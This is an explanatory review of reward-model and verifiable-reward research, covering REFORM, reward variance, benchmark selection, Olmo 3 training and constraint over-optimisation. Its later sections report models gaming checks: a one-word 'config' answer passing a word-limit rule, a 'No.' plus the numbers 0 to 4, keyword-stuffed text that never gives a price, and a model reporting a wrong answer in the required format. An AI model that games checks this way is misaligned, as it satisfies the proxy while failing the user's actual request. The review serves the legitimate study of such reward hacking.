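If reward models share a mistake, developers need examples that correct it. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe REFORM, which uses a reward model to find its own errors.

1. REFORM selects the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, since earlier work suggested that these influence it most.
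2. For each prompt, a language model tuned on the preferences writes a new answer. At each token, the method considers only the most likely continuations and favours those that lower the reward. The result should be a good answer with a bad score.
3. A second language model, trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed, writes bad answers in the same way, but the method favours continuations that raise the reward.
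4. REFORM keeps a new answer only if its score reverses the correct order, adds it to the data with the right label, and trains a new reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang used the method to enlarge two datasets on harmful and harmless answers by about 10% each. They altered the test answers by adding padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. The new 7-billion-parameter reward models usually lost less accuracy than the originals under these changes, though capital letters were a partial exception. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both differences are small for tests with 512 pairs.

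Language models tuned with REFORM's new reward model were at least as harmless as those tuned with the old one, according to a judge model, and similarly fluent. This held for best-of-16, PPO and DPO. However, the PPO runs used early stopping, and the published comparison does not follow quality far into training, so these experiments do not test whether REFORM postpones the decline.

The method also depends on its automatic labels being right. It assumes that a language model tuned on the preferences still writes a good answer when the search pushes the reward down. Judge models' ratings usually matched these labels, but Pathmanathan and Huang suggest asking people to check the new pairs. They do not claim the resulting reward models are robust in general, because no search can cover every possible failure.

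### Accuracy and the speed of training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model could put every answer the language model is likely to write in the right order while scoring them all between 0.500 and 0.501. Its accuracy would be perfect, but reinforcement learning would get almost no signal from it, because better answers would earn hardly any more reward than worse ones.

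Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this precise using the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across answers that the language model writes to the same prompt. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. To test this, they trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a strong public reward model as the gold standard. They varied the share of prompts whose training pairs contained the Pythia model's own answers and scaled all the rewards to a common range. They also made an altered version of the gold model that ranked answers in the same order but gave them nearly equal scores. The table shows three of the five reward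 models, the altered gold model and the original gold model.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half own answers, half dataset answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
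| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The altered gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first few passes, training on some of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. The gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on dataset answers. The negative correlation depends partly on the altered gold model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.94.

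These results concern how fast the model improves more than how high its performance peaks. With longer training on a learned reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner than it did when training on the gold model, and could fall. Reward models that were accurate on dataset answers but not on the language model's own answers trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' experiments, in which fresh comparisons helped. It also means that a reward model can be accurate on a fixed test set and still make the errors that matter most.

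The best reward model also depends on the language model. Razin and colleagues tuned several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No reward model was best for all of them. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own reward. It did not produce the largest rise in the gold reward because it was too inaccurate, so a reward model needs both variance and accuracy.

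### Choosing a reward model by benchmark

Accuracy is a better guide for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly always picks the best one, however small the differences between its scores. *RM-Bench* (2024) supports this. Reward models that scored higher on its benchmark picked better answers from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on the mathematics test MATH and the coding test HumanEval.

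The link is weaker for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with mostly new prompts written by people. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results and were a useful but less complete guide to performance after PPO. That performance could drop considerably when the reward model and the language model came from different families, even if the reward model scored highly.

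A practical way to choose a reward model is to discard inaccurate candidates using a benchmark, then try the rest in short training runs on the intended language model. These runs need an independent measure of quality and should continue past the point where quality is likely to peak, since a reward model that produces fast improvement may also lead to an earlier decline.

### What these studies measured

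Most of the studies used another reward model or a judge to estimate quality, and few measured instruction-following or mathematics directly.

| Study | What varied | How the study measured the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward-model size and data | Gold reward |
| Aouad and colleagues | Amount of data | Gold reward |
| Wolf and colleagues | Rounds of new comparisons | Gold reward |
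| Coste and colleagues | Ensembles | Mainly gold reward |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy and reward variance | Gold reward |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Ensembles | A larger reward model and a judge, on summaries and chat |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Training on discovered mistakes | Harmfulness rated by a judge, fluency and variety |
| *RM-Bench* | Reward-model accuracy | Mathematics and code, with best-of-n |
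| Malik and colleagues | Reward-model accuracy | Reward models' choices in six areas, including mathematics and precise instructions, plus best-of-n and PPO results |

The experiments by Aouad and colleagues and in *RM-Bench* do not show whether a better reward model would postpone a fall in IFEval or GSM8K scores during training. About a tenth of Aouad and colleagues' test prompts were mathematical, but they used the gold model to score those answers too, rather than checking whether they were correct. *RM-Bench* did test for correct answers, but it used best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged.

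RewardBench 2 measures how well reward models recognise these qualities. To test precise instruction-following, Malik and colleagues added constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to real prompts and offered four answers, only one of which obeyed. The leading reward model in the published ranking chose correctly on 66.3% of these prompts, compared with 77.6% in mathematics and 96.7% in safety. Fourteen of the 21 ranked models, which include general language models used as judges, scored below 50% on precise instructions, where guessing would give 25%.

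Such weaknesses could help explain why precise instruction-following declined in the long PPO run on Tülu 2 while judged chat quality kept rising. If a reward model often misses broken constraints, training against it does little to discourage them.

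## Do automatically checked rewards avoid the problem?

Automatically checked rewards remove one cause of over-optimisation, the errors of a learned reward model. A model can still over-optimise these rewards, because each check covers only part of what makes an answer good. In Olmo 3, training on such rewards greatly improved mathematics and precise instruction-following, but judged chat quality fell in three of four models.

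### How the checks work

Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage starts from the DPO model. Ettinger and colleagues used a different reward for each kind of prompt.

| Prompts | Share of prompts, Think models | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29% | 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one, otherwise 0 |
| Checkable constraints | 29% | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
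| Code | 22% | Share of test cases passed, or 1 only if all pass |
| General chat | 20% | A judge model's score between 0 and 1 |

A fifth of the prompts therefore still depend on a learned proxy. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The team used no KL penalty and reports that its absence caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

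The mathematics check cannot reward a wrong answer for being long or confident. But it compares only final answers, so a correct number reached through faulty reasoning earns full reward. Code checks depend on the quality of their tests. For several datasets, language models wrote both the tests and the solutions used to validate them. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the tests that the solution failed.

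### Olmo 3's gains and losses

The table gives scores after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The 32B Think model has two later scores, from 750 and 2,300 updates.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 75.9 → 88.2 | 28.3 → 41.6 | 62.7 → 64.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| 32B Think | 80.6 → 89.0 → 93.8 | 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 | 70.7 → 72.5 → 78.1 | 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 |
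| 7B Instruct | 82.0 → 85.6 | 29.3 → 32.3 | 20.4 → 32.5 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| 32B Instruct | 87.3 → 88.8 | 36.3 → 39.7 | 23.3 → 57.9 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

Precise instruction-following improved in all four models, and the Think models gained back more than they had lost during DPO. The 32B Instruct model's AIME 2025 score more than doubled. Longer answers may account for some of that gain. Leaked test answers are an unlikely explanation, because training the base model on random rewards produced no improvement. The 7B Think model's AIME 2024 score, however, fell from 74.6 to 71.6, a larger drop than sampling noise would normally cause.

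After a longer run of 2,300 updates, the 32B Think model's AlpacaEval score had returned to 69.1, its level before DPO, while its checked scores were still climbing. The team stopped there because it ran out of computing time. Long runs are becoming normal. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, but more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026.

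A lower AlpacaEval score could just mean a plainer style. Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured the loss more directly in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). They gave Olmo 3 models IFBench prompts and had a judge model rate how well each answer dealt with the underlying request, ignoring the constraint. After reinforcement learning, more answers met the constraints but the ratings fell in all three pairs of models compared.

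### Over-optimising an exact check

Training on constraints alone makes the trade-off much sharper. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model this way after its DPO stage. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its GSM8K score barely changed, from 84.3 to 83.2.

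One of their examples is a pricing problem about a flower shop, with instructions to write at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight six sections. The over-optimised answer repeats the keywords in bold and never mentions a price. Text like this can satisfy every constraint, in which case the program correctly passes it, but the user wants a solution that also meets the constraints. This is over-optimisation even though the check makes no mistakes, because the proxy improves while performance on the true objective falls.

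Suppose a prompt forbids using any word more than five times, and full answers pass 20% of the time while one-line answers always pass. One-line answers then earn 0.8 more reward on average, so training favours them unless the model learns to write full answers that pass. If full answers already passed 90% of the time, the difference would be only 0.1. Training should therefore favour one-line answers most strongly when full answers rarely meet the constraint.

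Yoon and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on constraints alone, in five settings. Compliance rose most and quality fell most for rules about individual words, which initially were hardest for the models, and answers became much shorter. Averaged over all constraints, the pass rate on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. When asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, one model answered only "config" and passed.

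Answer quality fell even on prompts where the model had met the constraint both before and after training. Ratings dropped by 1.26 points on those prompts, and by 2.05 points on prompts where it had failed before training and passed afterwards. Much larger models have similar failures. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it replied with "No." and the numbers 0 to 4. The judges rated that answer 2.0, compared with 9.3 for its answer without the constraint.

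### Protecting what the checks leave out

Training on a mix of tasks can reduce the damage. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the fine-tuned 7B Think model on IFEval-style constraints alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. When the training also included mathematics, code and chat scored by a judge, the IFEval score reached a similar level and the AlpacaEval score stayed high.

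The mixed run had lower training rewards for mathematics, constraints and chat than runs on each domain alone, but its benchmark scores were similar or better. The team suggests that mixing prevents some over-optimisation. A simpler explanation for the lower rewards is that the mixed run trained less on each domain. But the run on constraints alone got a higher reward without a clearly better IFEval score, so the extra reward reflected little improvement in instruction-following.

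The experiment does not separate the effect of varied tasks from that of the judge's reward for chat. Pyatkin and colleagues tested a learned reward on the constraint prompts themselves. If an answer earned some reward from the checks, it gained another 1 when a reward model scored it above 7 and lost 0.5 otherwise. AlpacaEval ended at 31.6, close to its starting value, but IFEval reached only 86.1. The reward model protected chat quality but removed more than half the IFEval gain.

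A judge can also help with precision. *VerIF* (2025) combines code checks with a language-model verifier. Removing the language model lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7 and the score on CFBench, another instruction-following test, from 72 to 59. *Tulu 3* (2024), however, found that adding reward-model scores to verifiable rewards gave worse results than verifiable rewards alone. Its experiments included GSM8K and MATH, where checking the final answer covers more of what matters, so a learned score may have added mostly noise.

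A KL penalty is a poor substitute. Yoon and colleagues tested several penalty strengths on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With the strongest penalty, quality stayed at its original 3.98, but the pass rate rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. With a weak penalty, the pass rate reached 41.4%, but quality fell to 2.16. The penalty mostly limited training, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards.

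Their own method, CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and answer $y$,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c) = \log p(c\mid x,y) + \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(c\mid x)$$

The check stands in for the first term on the right. The second term measures how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraints, and ordinary training on checks leaves this term out. The last term does not depend on the answer.

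Rewarding the second term directly gave the model another proxy to exploit. The Qwen3 model wrote long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and its quality rating fell to 1.91. CALIF instead sets a range, using the likelihoods of two answers from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. An answer inside the range earns a small bonus if it also earns reward from the checks. An answer above the range earns nothing. Across the five settings, the pass rate rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half the usual size, but quality stayed at about 4.6 instead of falling.

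### Starting from the fine-tuned model or the DPO model

Preference tuning still helps when reinforcement learning follows it. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning on two versions of the 7B Think model, one from before its DPO stage and one from after.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | IFEval | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
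| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 | 62.9 |

The full training sequence had the highest average. DPO's benefit lasted best where training on automatically checked rewards had little effect. On AlpacaEval, the model that started from DPO stayed ahead throughout, but on OMEGA, whose problem types were in the training data, the two models scored similarly. DPO slightly lowered the IFEval score at first, but both models finished near 82.5. These scores come from a single evaluation, and the DPO route also included more training in total.

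Other results also favour starting from the DPO model. In Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint training, IFEval scores reached 89.7 from the DPO model and 85.8 from the fine-tuned one. In *Tulu 3*, both starting points reached the same training reward on GSM8K, but the fine-tuned model needed a larger KL divergence from its starting point to get there. Larger KL divergences typically came with lower average scores, so a better starting point may reduce over-optimisation.

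Exact checks worked far better as rewards than as a way to label DPO pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues took answers from five other models and paired those that met every constraint with those that broke at least one. Further DPO on these pairs left the Tülu 3 DPO model at 79.7 on IFEval, slightly below its starting score. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of checking the answers the model currently writes.

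Learned rewards still seem necessary for chat. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the type of reward while keeping the optimiser and the number of prompts fixed. Verifiable rewards improved reasoning, but their gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from a reward model. Training on open-ended prompts with a reward model also greatly improved reasoning and coding. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends skipping preference tuning when correctness is the goal and can be checked, but keeping it for agents that talk to users.

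### When a trained format overrides the request

A check on a mathematics answer usually needs the answer in a fixed place, so training also rewards the format. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (September 2026), Chang, Zhang and Wu tested whether this makes a model worse at using a different format when a user asks for it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K for 100 updates, rewarding correct answers either inside a box or after four hash signs. They then tested each trained model with requests for both formats.

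Before training, the model used the hash format in 95.5% of its answers when asked to. After training with boxes, five runs with different random seeds gave these results:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers using the requested hash format | 60.1% | 25.6% | 98.0% | 59.5% | 21.1% |

In the four runs that got worse, almost every answer without the hash format used a box instead. The same four runs also got worse with two other wordings of the request. When Chang and colleagues scored the answers with a program that accepts either format, a mismatch between the trained and requested formats made almost no difference on average, so the model's arithmetic was not the problem.

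One run improved slightly, so the conflict is not inevitable. An OLMo 2 model tested with two other formats, JSON and XML, showed differences of less than one point.

Rewarding a format can also make progress in mathematics look larger than it is. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to mark its answers with hash signs, its accuracy rose by 64 points according to a program that accepted only that format. Human annotators judged which answer each response in a sample committed to, and by their judgements the gain in correct answers was about 2 to 5 points. That estimate is very uncertain, but even allowing for sampling error, the program overstated the gain by at least 34 points. A model can also write the correct answer but report a wrong one in the required format. On 67 of 500 harder problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with hash signs put the correct answer in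 a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. In one case it derived −50 and then reported 50.
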